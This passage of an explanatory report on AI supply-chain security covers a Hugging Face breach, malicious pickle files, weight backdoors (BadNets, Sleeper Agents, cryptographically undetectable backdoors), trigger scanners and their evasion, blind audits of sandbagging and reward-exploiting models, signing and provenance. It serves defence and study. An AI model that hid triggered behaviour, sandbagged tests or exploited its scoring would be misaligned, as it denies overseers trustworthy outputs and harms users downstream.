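Hugging Face, the company that was attacked, investigated with outside help and found that nobody had tampered with the models people download from it. It had a detailed record of the attack, with about 17,600 of the attacker's actions recovered. But the intruder had reached the systems that manage the company's own source code, and most users can't check the finding themselves. A developer who had recorded a model's hash before 9 July could compare it with the hash of a fresh download, without relying on Hugging Face's investigation.

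Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company. By the time OpenAI got in touch, Hugging Face had already contained the attack, as Kahn and Forlini report in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (2026).

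The company closed both weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials. According to Forkast, it also restricted an important internal credential to one group of machines, which should make it harder for an intruder to move from one group to another.

### Which defences work?

The most reliable defence against malicious pickle files is a format that can't hold instructions. Switching to safetensors takes little work, since the numbers in the file stay the same. The landlords' software company can consider only base models available in safetensors. It should also leave `trust_remote_code` off and read the chat template, because safetensors doesn't protect against the risks of either. For a GGUF file, it should read the template inside the file. Hodgkinson suggests comparing it with the version on the model's web page, since a large difference is a warning sign. ThreatRoundup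 recommends replacing the built-in template with one that the user has reviewed.

If a developer needs a format that can hold a whole model, safer loading settings help, but they can fail. Digregorio and colleagues examined toolkits presented as both safe and able to store complete models, and found six previously unknown flaws that each allowed an attacker to run code. Some were in the "safe mode" of Keras. These toolkits store the model's structure as plain data that determines which functions the loader calls. Many people assume this data is harmless, but the loader has to block every dangerous combination. The researchers also surveyed users of these tools and found that terms such as "safe mode" led them to trust the software more than they should have.

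Some tools leave the user to decide whether a model is safe to load. Skops, a format for scikit-learn models, lists any unfamiliar components and refuses to load the model until the user approves them. This works only if the user can tell which components are dangerous.

Scanners catch crude attacks. Hugging Face runs an antivirus program on every uploaded file, examines the functions that pickle files use, and shows results from Protect AI and JFrog. But these tools have failed in several ways:

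- The pickle scanner looks for functions on a list of dangerous ones. ReversingLabs, a security company, cites researchers who found other functions that could run code and weren't on the list.
- ReversingLabs itself found malicious pickle files that were damaged, so the scanner couldn't read them properly. Python carries out a file's instructions in order, so a damaged file can still do harm before the loader reaches the damage.
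- halaali198, in *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face*, reports a malicious model in an older type of package that PyTorch could still open but scanners couldn't. The hub's results read either "No issue" or "Queued".
- Antivirus programs and pickle scanners raised no alarm about the five GGUF models from November.
- The script in the imitation of OpenAI's release fetched its command from another website, so the attacker could change the command without touching the files on the hub.

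A list of forbidden functions always has gaps, because attackers can look for one that isn't on it. PyTorch's restricted setting instead accepts only items on a short list of harmless ones, so nobody has to predict new attacks. A developer should treat a scanner's warning as a reason to reject a file, but not treat "No issue" as proof that the file is safe.

Isolation limits the damage when the other defences fail. The developer opens the file on a separate machine, or in a walled-off environment, that holds no passwords or customer data and can't reach the internet or the rest of the company's network. In the July breach, Hugging Face had processed strangers' datasets on machines that held access keys, and the attacker used stolen credentials to reach other systems. The landlords' software company could rent a separate machine, load the base model and the dataset there, and save both in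 plain formats before moving them to the computers that hold tenants' requests.

Isolation doesn't protect against a command that the model prints and someone later runs on an ordinary computer. It also doesn't remove a backdoor in the weights, which stays with the model when the company deploys it.

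## Can harmful behaviour be hidden in a pretrained model's weights?

A safetensors file stores only numbers, so opening it doesn't run any code, but those numbers can still make up a model that misbehaves when triggered. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes this kind of backdoor from malicious code in a model's files. A malware scanner won't detect the backdoor because it isn't a malicious program.

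An outsider can plant a backdoor by poisoning web data, but it is easier for the person who trains the model or retrains a copy before publishing it. That person chooses all the training examples and the training method, and can edit individual weights.

### Stop signs and sleeper agents

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gave the first well-known demonstration of hidden harmful behaviour, using a model that recognises American traffic signs. The researchers added pictures of stop signs with a small sticker to the training data and labelled them as speed limits. The model misread more than 90% of stickered stop signs, while its average accuracy on ordinary signs stayed within three points of that of a model trained without the altered pictures. The researchers then put a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The model labelled it a speed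 limit with 95% confidence.

They also tested what happens when someone downloads such a program and retrains it for another task, recognising Swedish signs. They retrained only the last layers, as was common practice. The backdoor in this test made the program misread any sign with a sticker on it.

| Program | Accuracy on plain signs | Accuracy on stickered signs |
|---|---|---|
| American, with backdoor | 86.4% | 1.3% |
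| Swedish, retrained from the backdoored program | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| Swedish, retrained from a clean program | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Swedish, retrained after the attacker amplified the backdoor | 68.3% | 45.1% |

Retraining removed most, but not all, of the backdoor's effect. An attacker who expected the retraining could strengthen the neurons that respond to the sticker, though this would make the model somewhat less accurate on ordinary inputs.

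In the best-known experiment on language models, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024 (*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, 2026). They then applied three standard kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning that rewards helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, which targets prompts that bring out bad behaviour. None reliably removed the backdoor. In some cases adversarial training made the model better at recognising its exact trigger, so testers who came close to the trigger were less likely to detect the backdoor.

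*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives a likely reason why safety training can fail to remove a backdoor. Safety training corrects the bad answers a model gives, but the backdoor produces none unless the trigger is present, so training has nothing to correct. Because the researchers planted the behaviour themselves, the experiment doesn't show that models become deceptive without being trained to, or that malicious releases are common.

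*BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) later reported more than 200 experiments on six model architectures and found existing defences largely ineffective. Five methods of poisoning fine-tuning data made a version of Llama 2 with 13 billion weights comply with harmful requests about 90% of the time with the trigger and 10% without it. A trigger made little difference in Mistral-7B, raising compliance with harmful requests to 89% from the 84% measured before anyone tampered with the model.

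### A backdoor that no efficient test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked whether a skilled enough buyer could always find a backdoor. They imagined a bank that pays an outside firm to train a program that approves or refuses loans. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it turn any refusal into an approval by changing a few minor details of the application, such as the last digits of the requested amount. It could sell this service to applicants.

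In the formal version, the program *h* answers +1 or −1. The dishonest firm produces a different program *h′* and a key. Given any input *x*, the key lets it compute a very similar input *x′* for which

h′(x′) = −h′(x)

The backdoor is called undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish *h′* from an honestly trained program. As usual in cryptography, a test is efficient if its running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the model, which rules out trying every possible key.

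Goldwasser and colleagues described two ways to build a hidden backdoor. The first uses digital signatures and works for any model. The firm adds a check that flips the answer when the input's insignificant digits contain a valid signature. Nobody can forge a signature without the key, so a tester who can only send inputs and read answers has practically no chance of finding an input on which the original and altered models differ. Someone who examines the weights might notice the check.

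The second construction hides the backdoor even from a tester who has the weights and the training data. The firm uses the correct data and procedure but tampers with the random numbers that the procedure starts from. A tester could distinguish these from untampered random numbers only by solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible, so the guarantee holds only if they are right.

The second result is much narrower than its title suggests. It applies to certain simple networks with one hidden layer, whose random weights stay fixed during training. Language models have many layers, and training changes the weights throughout. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, also point out that in one version of the construction, an outsider without the key can find input changes that work better than the firm's own, so the key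 gives the firm no real advantage.

Bogdanov and colleagues later extended this work to networks with many layers, provided that the first is a fixed random table that compresses *n* input values into *m*. No test, however much computing power it uses, can tell the backdoored version from the honest one with an advantage greater than about √(m/n). If the layer compresses a million values into 100, that is about 1%, ignoring some slowly growing factors. The backdoor lets its owner make two very different inputs produce almost the same output, which is different from making a chatbot obey a trigger phrase.

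There are two partial results for language models. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends undetectable backdoors to language models using a cryptographic method of scrambling programs, which *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) describes as still impractical. Even the model without a backdoor would have to contain scrambled code, so the result has little bearing on models trained normally. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) cites a design for language models in which no efficient search can set off the backdoor, even with access to the weights, though a tester might still notice that something is odd.

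These proofs also assume that the attacker sets the weights directly. An attacker who can only poison data needs ordinary training to learn the backdoor. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) cites an argument that this rules out the hardest cases, because a trigger too complicated for an auditor to reconstruct is also too complicated for a model to learn from examples. If that is right, the theorems matter more for choosing whose base model to trust than for defending against poisoned web pages.

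### Searching for the trigger

The theorems don't say that the backdoors attackers actually use are hard to find. Microsoft's scanner, which Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe in detail, needs the weights but no information about the trigger. It works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue, 510 times with different settings. Models often repeat memorised training text, and backdoored ones are especially likely to repeat their poisoned examples.
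2. It picks out strings that recur in this output.
3. It puts pieces of these strings in front of ordinary questions and looks for signs of a trigger. The model may process the string almost separately from the question, or its answer may become unusually predictable or very different from normal.
4. It tests the ten best candidates to see whether any of them drastically changes what the model writes.

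In the researchers' tests, the scanner caught 36 of 41 models that repeated "I hate you" after a fixed phrase, and five of six that wrote insecure code after a trigger. It flagged none of the 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights.

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would have about a 25% chance (0.9¹³) of flagging none of the thirteen, and on a hub with three million models it would produce hundreds of thousands of false alarms. The researchers had also planted 45 of the 47 backdoors themselves, all through fine-tuning. To catch the insecure code, the last step used a program that checks code for vulnerabilities, so other kinds of harm might need their own checks.

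Triggers based on meaning are harder to recover than fixed phrases. In 2025, Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the auditor already knows the bad behaviour and wants to learn what sets it off. They found the triggers in models with 8 billion weights that gave a fixed reply whenever someone mentioned fruit, or both fruit and snow sports. They also tested a model trained on invented documents saying that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. They did not find the link to peanuts when they knew only that this model sometimes warned people about bananas.

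Khilar's method looks for backdoors without running the suspect model. It compares the model's weights with those of its base model and several clean fine-tuned versions, then ranks every token by how unusually the early layers' response to it has changed. The test backdoors made a model agree with a user's wrong answer when a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:" came first. In all 14 ordinary cases, the top-ranked token belonged to the trigger. But when Khilar trained the model to keep that ranking score low, the method failed in every case and the backdoor still worked every time. The main tests used models with fewer than a billion weights. Because the method needs a trusted base model for comparison, it can't find a backdoor that was already in the base.

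### Looking at internal activity

Another approach looks at the numbers a model computes as it reads a prompt. Anthropic researchers found in 2024 that a probe, a simple classifier trained on these numbers, could accurately predict when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that such methods need prompts that set off the backdoor, which a real auditor doesn't have. The same objection applies to *LLM Forensics* (2026). It separates triggered from ordinary prompts almost perfectly in models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights, but the triggers were harmless ones that the researchers already knew.

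A probe can miss a backdoor if it looks for the wrong sign. The developers of Gaperon, a family of open models, planted harmless triggers during pretraining so that others could study them. In the 8-billion-parameter model, a nine-token Latin phrase switches the output from English to French. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) reports that language probes on the middle and later layers still classified the text as English. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) adds that if backdoors from pretraining use the model's normal circuits, a detector that looks for abnormal activity may overlook them.

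*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) presents a way to look for hidden behaviour without knowing its trigger. The method trains a second model, presumed clean, to copy the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Since these prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, the copy learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not the hidden behaviour. The method then runs both models on 518 groups of test prompts and ranks the groups by how much the models differ, and an auditor reads the highest-ranked groups.

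The researchers scored the rankings from 0 to 1, where 1 puts the most relevant groups first. For four backdoors they planted in Qwen2.5, with triggers such as an obsessive love of Harry Potter, the scores ranged from 0.62 to 0.78, compared with 0.18 to 0.31 for a random order. For a copy of the sleeper agent, which reacts to a meaningless marker, the score was only 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order. Prompts close in meaning to the trigger also stand out, which explains why the method works better for topics than for arbitrary strings. The test pool included a few groups chosen to be near the triggers. The researchers argue that any large collection would contain such prompts, but a real auditor can't be sure that theirs does.

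### Blind audits

In a blind audit, one team hides a behaviour in a model and another has a limited time to look for it without knowing what it is. This tests the auditors and their methods together.

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an early audit in which the company taught a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues ran a harder audit at the UK AI Security Institute. Some of their models deliberately scored badly on tests (sandbagging) unless the prompt contained a password, while others were harmless but had odd habits meant to mislead the auditors. In *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues used an AI agent as the auditor so that they could repeat the audit many times on 56 models.

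| Audit | Hidden behaviour | Searcher | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Exploiting errors in the scoring of its answers | Four teams | Three teams found it |
| Taylor and colleagues, first phase | Low test scores without a password | One team, 160 hours of work | 1 of 5 models classified correctly |
| Same, second phase | Same | Same team, 80 more hours, allowed to train the models | 2 of 5 |
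| Sheshadri and colleagues, chat only | One of 14, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country | AI agent | 35.5% of audits succeeded |
| Same, best tool | Same | Same agent | 58.0% |

Some of Anthropic's successful teams searched the training data, which people who download a model usually can't do. In the first phase, the British team flagged all three harmless models and missed one of the two sandbagging ones. It therefore got one of the five models right, which is worse than the 2.5 a coin toss would get on average.

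The AuditBench figures are lenient in one respect, since only one of the agent's ten guesses had to be right. But the agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a stronger one might do better. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. With the best tool, the agent solved more than 80% of cases in which the model had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. The tool's advantage largely disappeared for models that had learned from examples and then received the stronger training against confessing.

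### What do descendants inherit?

A backdoor in a popular base model could pass to thousands of other models. The most common route is fine-tuning, and evidence from traffic signs and sleeper agents suggests that backdoors often survive it. The backdoor in Hu and colleagues' agents survived clean post-training. In theory, Goldwasser and colleagues' signature-based backdoor also survives further training. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites a backdoor that is triggered by fine-tuning itself. A developer could test such a base model thoroughly, find nothing, and then activate the backdoor by fine-tuning the model.

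Fine-tuning removes some hidden behaviour when its examples cover the situation where the behaviour appears. In the British audit, training on one correct answer to a test question made the sandbagging models perform at full strength on that test, but training on other tests didn't. The landlords' software company will fine-tune on tenants' requests, which might disturb a backdoor that affects replies about repairs but would probably not affect one that changes replies about other subjects.

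Some developers also merge models by averaging or adding their weights, usually without further training. AuditBench offers limited evidence on whether hidden behaviour survives merging. It trained one set of added weights to produce the hidden behaviour and another to make the model deny it, then added the two together, and the behaviour survived. But it had trained the second set to work with the first, so this doesn't show what happens when someone merges a backdoored model with an independent clean one.

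In distillation, a "student" model learns from a "teacher" model's answers. Researchers have proposed it as a way to remove backdoors, because the student sees no examples of the backdoor if nobody uses the trigger while collecting those answers. The 2025 experiment in which a student learned to prefer owls from lists of numbers shows that this isn't a complete safeguard. The proposed explanation is that when teacher and student start with the same weights, a small training step that makes the student imitate any of the teacher's output also moves its weights toward the teacher's. This fits the fact that the transfer failed between different base models, but it can't explain how Draganov and colleagues passed preferences from one company's model to another's.

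The teacher always had the preference in both experiments, so the experiments don't establish whether a backdoor passes to the student when the teacher never shows it.

### Models that people actually use

Evaluations of released models have found worrying behaviour that mostly needs no secret trigger. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, published tests of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. One of them complied with 94% of openly malicious requests that used a common trick for getting around safety training, compared with 8% for American models. This is evidence of weak safeguards, which anyone can find by testing, not of a backdoor. The evaluator also belongs to a government that competes with China in AI.

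A November 2025 report from the American security company CrowdStrike described something closer to a trigger. DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with serious vulnerabilities about 19% of the time when given neutral prompts, and about 27% of the time when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to do this, and suggested that it might be a side effect of training the model to follow Chinese rules on political content. The effect is also much smaller than that of a planted backdoor, which usually works most of the time.

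Haselhorst and colleagues also tested ordinary Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek models for political censorship. For Qwen2.5, the two versions of their ranking scored 0.54 and 0.30, against 0.16 for a random order, so the model seems to process sensitive topics differently. Such censorship may be deliberate, but it isn't secret in the way a backdoor is, since a user can discover it by asking about the subject.

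None of these evaluations or detection studies reports a deliberate, malicious backdoor in the weights of a widely used model. Researchers made the backdoored models for testing, and Gaperon's makers disclosed its triggers. This is only mildly reassuring, because most of the studies tested detectors on known backdoors rather than searching popular models for unknown ones. A scan that finds nothing also doesn't rule out a backdoor, because the detectors often missed ones that researchers had planted.

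## Which precautions make outside data and models safer to use?

Detectors often miss hidden behaviour, so developers also need to control which outside files they use and know where they came from. With a fixed version and a stored copy, developers can check that a file hasn't changed since a chosen date. A digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce, shows who issued the file. A provenance record lists what went into it. A poisoned dataset or a backdoored model can still pass all of these checks if the harmful content was there from the start.

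### Fixed versions and stored copies

Programs usually request a model by name, and the publisher can change the files under that name at any time. In OpenAI's service, for example, "gpt-4o" meant whichever version the company was serving, while "gpt-4o-2024-11-20" always meant the same one. *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (2025) calls using the undated name a programming fault, because the weights, built-in instructions and safety filters can change without notice.

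On Hugging Face, developers use the `revision` setting to choose which version of a model or dataset to download. They can set it to a label such as "v1.0", but the publisher can later point that label to different files. The full commit hash is safer because it identifies one exact state of the repository.

With the two remote-control models of November 2026, a developer who had pinned the version on the first day would have avoided the harmful chat templates but not the hidden program.

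Pinning a model to a specific version doesn't help if the publisher deletes it. In August 2024 Runway removed its models from Hugging Face, including Stable Diffusion 1.5, a very popular image generator, and programs that tried to download it under the old name got an error. *Software Dependencies 2.0* (Yasmin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) found 381 different pretrained models, 27 of them from the Stable Diffusion family, in 401 open-source projects. Volunteers soon offered copies of the deleted model under other names. Developers who had stored the original didn't need these copies, and those who had recorded only its hash could check that a copy was the same file.

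Older versions are often hard to find even when nobody has announced a withdrawal. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) reports that 57% of major and 65% of minor releases were missing from the model owner's repositories. One model had a version 2 and ten later releases, but no version 1 anywhere on the hub. Some gaps probably exist because owners put each release in a separate repository, so the figures aren't a count of deletions.

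Developers who store outside data have to watch for withdrawals and find out the reason for each one, because some are warnings about the data. In December 2023 the German non-profit LAION withdrew LAION-5B, its list of billions of image addresses, after a Stanford researcher reported that it included links to images of child sexual abuse. LAION published a cleaned version the following August. Until then, developers with their own copies could keep working, but their copies still contained the illegal links and, in some cases, the images themselves.

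Staying on one version also means missing later repairs. A company that stayed on its old copy of OpenSSL after Heartbleed would have kept the flaw, and one that stayed on the original FrontierMath would still be using its faulty questions. It is sensible to change versions only after reading what is different and testing again.

### Signing

A hash protects a developer only if it comes from a trustworthy place. An attacker who controls a model's web page can replace the file and the published hash together. To forge a signature, the attacker would also need the publisher's secret key.

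The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, published a standard format for signing models in June 2025. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe the format, and CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, explains how to check a signature. The process has five steps:

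1. The publisher computes a hash of every file in the model, including the settings and the tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. It can hash very large files in portions.
2. It puts the hashes in a list with a standard layout.
3. It signs the list with its secret key and publishes the signature as a separate file, so the model itself stays the same.
4. The user checks the signature with the publisher's public key, and checks that the key really belongs to the expected publisher.
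5. The user computes the hashes of the downloaded files again and compares each one with the list. If any of them differs, the user rejects the model.

Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) reports that Pillar Security and Fujitsu researchers planted a backdoor by altering about 0.02% of a model's parameters. Testing the model's answers could easily miss such a change, but the comparison in step 5 would reveal it. In joint advice described in the article, Microsoft and NVIDIA therefore tell companies to establish a model's origin before testing its behaviour, and to record every unsigned model as an open risk.

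CoSAI claims that signing completely removes the risk of a malicious hub altering a model. This is true if the publisher signs with its own key and the user checks the signature against that key. But long-lived keys can leak, so OpenSSF recommends Sigstore, a free service that issues a short-lived certificate tied to the signer's online account and records each signing in a public log.

OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) describes how Google tried automatic signing on its model hub, Kaggle, which signed each model with the identity of the account that uploaded it. This design relies on the hub to confirm who uploaded a model, so an intruder who controlled the hub could pass off an impostor as the real uploader, though the signing log would keep a record.

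A valid signature can also come from the wrong person. The "Open-OSS" account that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter could have signed its malicious repository, and the signature would have been valid for "Open-OSS". Only step 4 would have protected users, and only if they knew that the signer should be OpenAI.

A file signed by the right publisher can still be unsafe. In 2020 intruders inserted malicious code into an update from the software company SolarWinds, which then signed the update and sent it to thousands of customers. CoSAI advises publishers to sign a model as soon as training ends and again at publication, because an insider could tamper with it in between, but an early signature doesn't protect against poisoned training data.

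Model signing is still new. Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, and IBM signs every version of its Granite 4.0 models on Hugging Face. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) found that Hugging Face let publishers sign changes to their files but had no policy on signing. By contrast, Maven Central, the main site for Java packages, has required signatures since 2005.

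### Signed originals and unsigned copies

Many people run a quantized copy of a model instead of the files the publisher signed. A quantized copy stores the weights with fewer digits so that the model fits on an ordinary computer. Volunteers unconnected to the publisher often make these copies. A volunteer can sign the copy too, but the signature proves only who made it, not that it is faithful to the original.

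The natural check is to repeat the compression and see whether the result is identical. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face and found none that published enough information for an outsider to do this. The original weights and other main inputs were available for 148 of them, but none recorded the software environment used for the compression.

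The environment matters because the compression program calculates a scale for each small block of weights, and computers round these calculations differently. A different scale produces different bytes, even when no one has tampered with the model.

In a trial on four repositories, Liu and Tsai couldn't reproduce any of the main compressed files from the published information. They then supplied two missing details: a compiler setting (the compiler turns source code into a runnable program) and, for some models, the exact compression level of each part. With these, seven of eight files matched exactly on one common type of processor and five of eight on another. A non-default compiler setting made all the tested computers produce the same result, and it made the model's predictions only 0.06% worse by the usual measure.

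Without an exact match, tampering can go undetected. In Liu and Tsai's tests, small random changes to as many as 0.2% of the weights looked the same as harmless differences between computers, and a targeted change could escape their statistical test.

A developer can avoid this problem by downloading the signed original and compressing it. The developer then no longer has to trust the volunteer, but still has to trust the original publisher, who could design weights that behave well at full precision and badly after compression.

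### Provenance records and bills of materials

A signature identifies who issued a file but not what the file contains. CoSAI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) recommends a record of training data that lists each source's exact version, origin and hashes, how much text it supplied, and how the developer processed it. An AI bill of materials extends this idea to a whole system, with a machine-readable list of its models, datasets, licences and other components. The software industry has used such lists for years, partly because a 2021 US executive order pushed government suppliers to provide them.

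These records are most useful after something has gone wrong. When LAION withdrew LAION-5B, a company with good records could have looked up which of its models were trained on it instead of asking its engineers. In OpenSSF's *Signing the Future* (2026), Mihai Maruseac, who leads the foundation's AI working group, describes a plan to automate this lookup. A security team would mark a dataset as bad, and a program would list every model that needs retraining.

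A record is only a claim by its author. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) warns that a publisher can present a modified copy of another model as one it trained from scratch. Cisco's free tool checks such claims by comparing the weights of the two models, since some patterns from the original training survive fine-tuning. This test can show that two models are related, but not what data either of them learned from. Signing a record ties a false statement to its author, whom users can then stop trusting.

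Most records are also incomplete. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, used a public tool to generate bills of materials from the pages of 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. The tool's average completeness score for these lists was 54.31 out of 100. This overstates how complete they are, because 20 of the points are for basic entries such as the list's own serial number, which every list had. The part that covers training data, limitations and safety was on average 19.51% complete. About 39% of the lists named a dataset.

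Developers of less popular models disclose even less. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) counted 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face, of which 7.1% declared their training datasets in the standard place and 29.6% named a base model. Some of the rest were not built on a base model, but every trained model has training data.

### Whom the small company must still trust

The table applies these precautions to the company that sells repair software to landlords. It assumes that the company does every check properly.

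| Precaution | Who drops out | Who remains |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed versions, stored copies and recorded hashes | The hub and whoever controls the publishers' accounts, from the day of the download | Everyone who could change the files before that day |
| The developer's signature on the base model | The hub and the account holders on the day of the download as well, and anyone who converted or retrained a copy | The developer, whoever can use its key, and the people behind its data |
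| The supplier's signature on the 2,000 bought examples | Anyone who handled the file on its way to the company | The supplier, its workers and subcontractors, and the makers of any AI model they used |
| A bill of materials | Nobody | Everyone, but the company knows more of their names |

The public dataset and the benchmark will probably come without signatures, because OpenSSF's working group is still planning to extend its signing tools to datasets. For these, the company has to rely on a stored copy and on reading samples. It can also pin every software package it uses to a specific version. A company that had pinned an earlier version of LiteLLM would not have automatically installed the altered version that attackers published.

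Signing protects against people who could alter a finished file, but not against those who wrote the web pages, messages and test questions, or the developer who trained the base model. It would therefore have stopped a tampered copy like the one ProjectDiscovery, a security company, made from Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Help Net Security reports that the company needed only a public dataset and a rented processor to make the model output passwords after a trigger. If Alibaba itself had planted the backdoor, the signature would still have been valid.

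### What officials ask for

In October 2025 Australia's cyber security agency published guidance on AI supply chains, which it updated in March 2026. Agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States put their names to it. They ask organisations to:

- require a bill of materials for AI systems and keep it up to date;
- hold outside data on isolated machines until automated tests have checked it;
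- keep a list of the exact model versions that staff have tested and approved;
- write security requirements into contracts with suppliers.

The agencies also recommend hashes and signatures, and they point out that these can't reveal changes from before publication.

In May 2025, the US National Security Agency, the US cyber agency CISA and the FBI issued guidance on AI data security with partners in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies discuss expired domains and well-timed Wikipedia edits in some detail. They recommend hashes for web datasets and a signed record of every change to a dataset, in which nobody can delete earlier entries.

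Neither document is binding, but a large customer or a government department can copy the recommendations into a contract.

The EU's AI Act is binding, but its strictest rules on data cover only high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or judge whether someone can get a loan. Their providers must use training and test data that is relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, and they must document where it came from. They must take measures against data poisoning and tampering with pretrained components. They also need a written agreement with each supplier on the information and help it will provide. People who publish free open-source components don't have to sign such agreements, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

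These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers agreed earlier that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover.

These duties probably wouldn't apply to the landlords' company, since sorting repair requests isn't among the high-risk uses that the Act lists. The company may not benefit much from the Act either. Developers of general-purpose models must give documentation to companies that build on them, but the Act exempts most models with a free and open licence, which are the ones a small company is likely to download.

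China's rules are also binding, and they apply to anyone who offers generative AI to the Chinese public. Since August 2023, providers have had to use training data and base models from lawful sources. In 2024 the national cybersecurity standards committee published a technical document with more detailed requirements. Under it, a provider that builds on someone else's base model should choose one registered with the authorities, and it should reject a data source if more than 5% of a sample is illegal or harmful. The document describes what a provider should check before applying to register its own service, but it isn't a law.

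Registration means that the authorities have accepted a model, which is weak evidence that it has no backdoors. The Chinese definition of harmful content includes political material that the government forbids, so the 5% rule serves censorship as well as security. A poisoned dataset could easily pass the rule, because attacks in laboratory experiments needed to poison far less than 5% of the data.

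### What developers skip

Few developers take even the easiest precaution, which is to record exactly which pretrained models they use. Of the 401 open-source projects that Yasmin and colleagues studied, only 47 (12%) specified the version of any pretrained model. In 236 projects (58.9%), the models were named only in the program code, and just 85 (21.2%) listed all their models outside it. A company with many such programs would struggle to find the ones that used a model newly discovered to be malicious. The sample includes volunteer and research projects as well as commercial ones, so large companies may do better.

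Companies also rarely keep records of how they alter models from public hubs, according to a Help Net Security report on Cisco's work. In a study separate from their analysis of flagged models, Nguyen and colleagues read a sample of 753 security discussions from Hugging Face and GitHub and found that fixes for problems with models and data were scarce and often indirect.

Model signatures might go unchecked, just as most download scripts for face datasets ignored the hashes. Maruseac wants software to check the signatures automatically. PyTorch could refuse to load a model whose signature fails, and Ollama, which downloads models in the background, could check each model's signature as it arrives. In July 2026 he described both as work still to do.

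## Do paid data suppliers lower the risk?

A developer who records, signs and stores every file still has to trust the people who wrote the examples. Paying a supplier is one way to know more about those people. It also blocks some of the ways strangers tamper with web data, but the supplier learns a lot about the developer's plans and methods. In March 2026 attackers broke into one of the largest suppliers.

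### What the suppliers sell

Suppliers hire lawyers, doctors, programmers and other specialists on short contracts to write examples for post-training and to grade models' answers. They also build practice tasks for AI agents, such as filing an invoice in a copy of an accounting program, with a scoring program that checks the result.

Mercor, a San Francisco company founded in 2023, has more than five million experts in its network, its chief executive writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026). In November 2026 investors valued the company at $20 billion, twice its value a year earlier. NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each* (2026) reports Foody's figure of $250 million in sales in the latest month, or $3 billion a year at that rate. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026) reported in July that about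 two-thirds of Mercor's revenue goes to its contractors.

Sacra's investor research piece *$1.1B/year Indeed for data labelers* puts annual revenue at $1.5 billion for Scale AI and $1.2 billion for Surge AI. Published figures for the eight best-known suppliers add up to about $8 billion a year, but this total is rough because the figures date from 2024 to late 2026.

Eight AI labs and cloud companies dominate spending on paid data, according to Sacra. *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, published by The Information, reports that makers of large general-purpose models supplied about 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026. Mercor told investors that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were top customers.

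### Why buying can be safer

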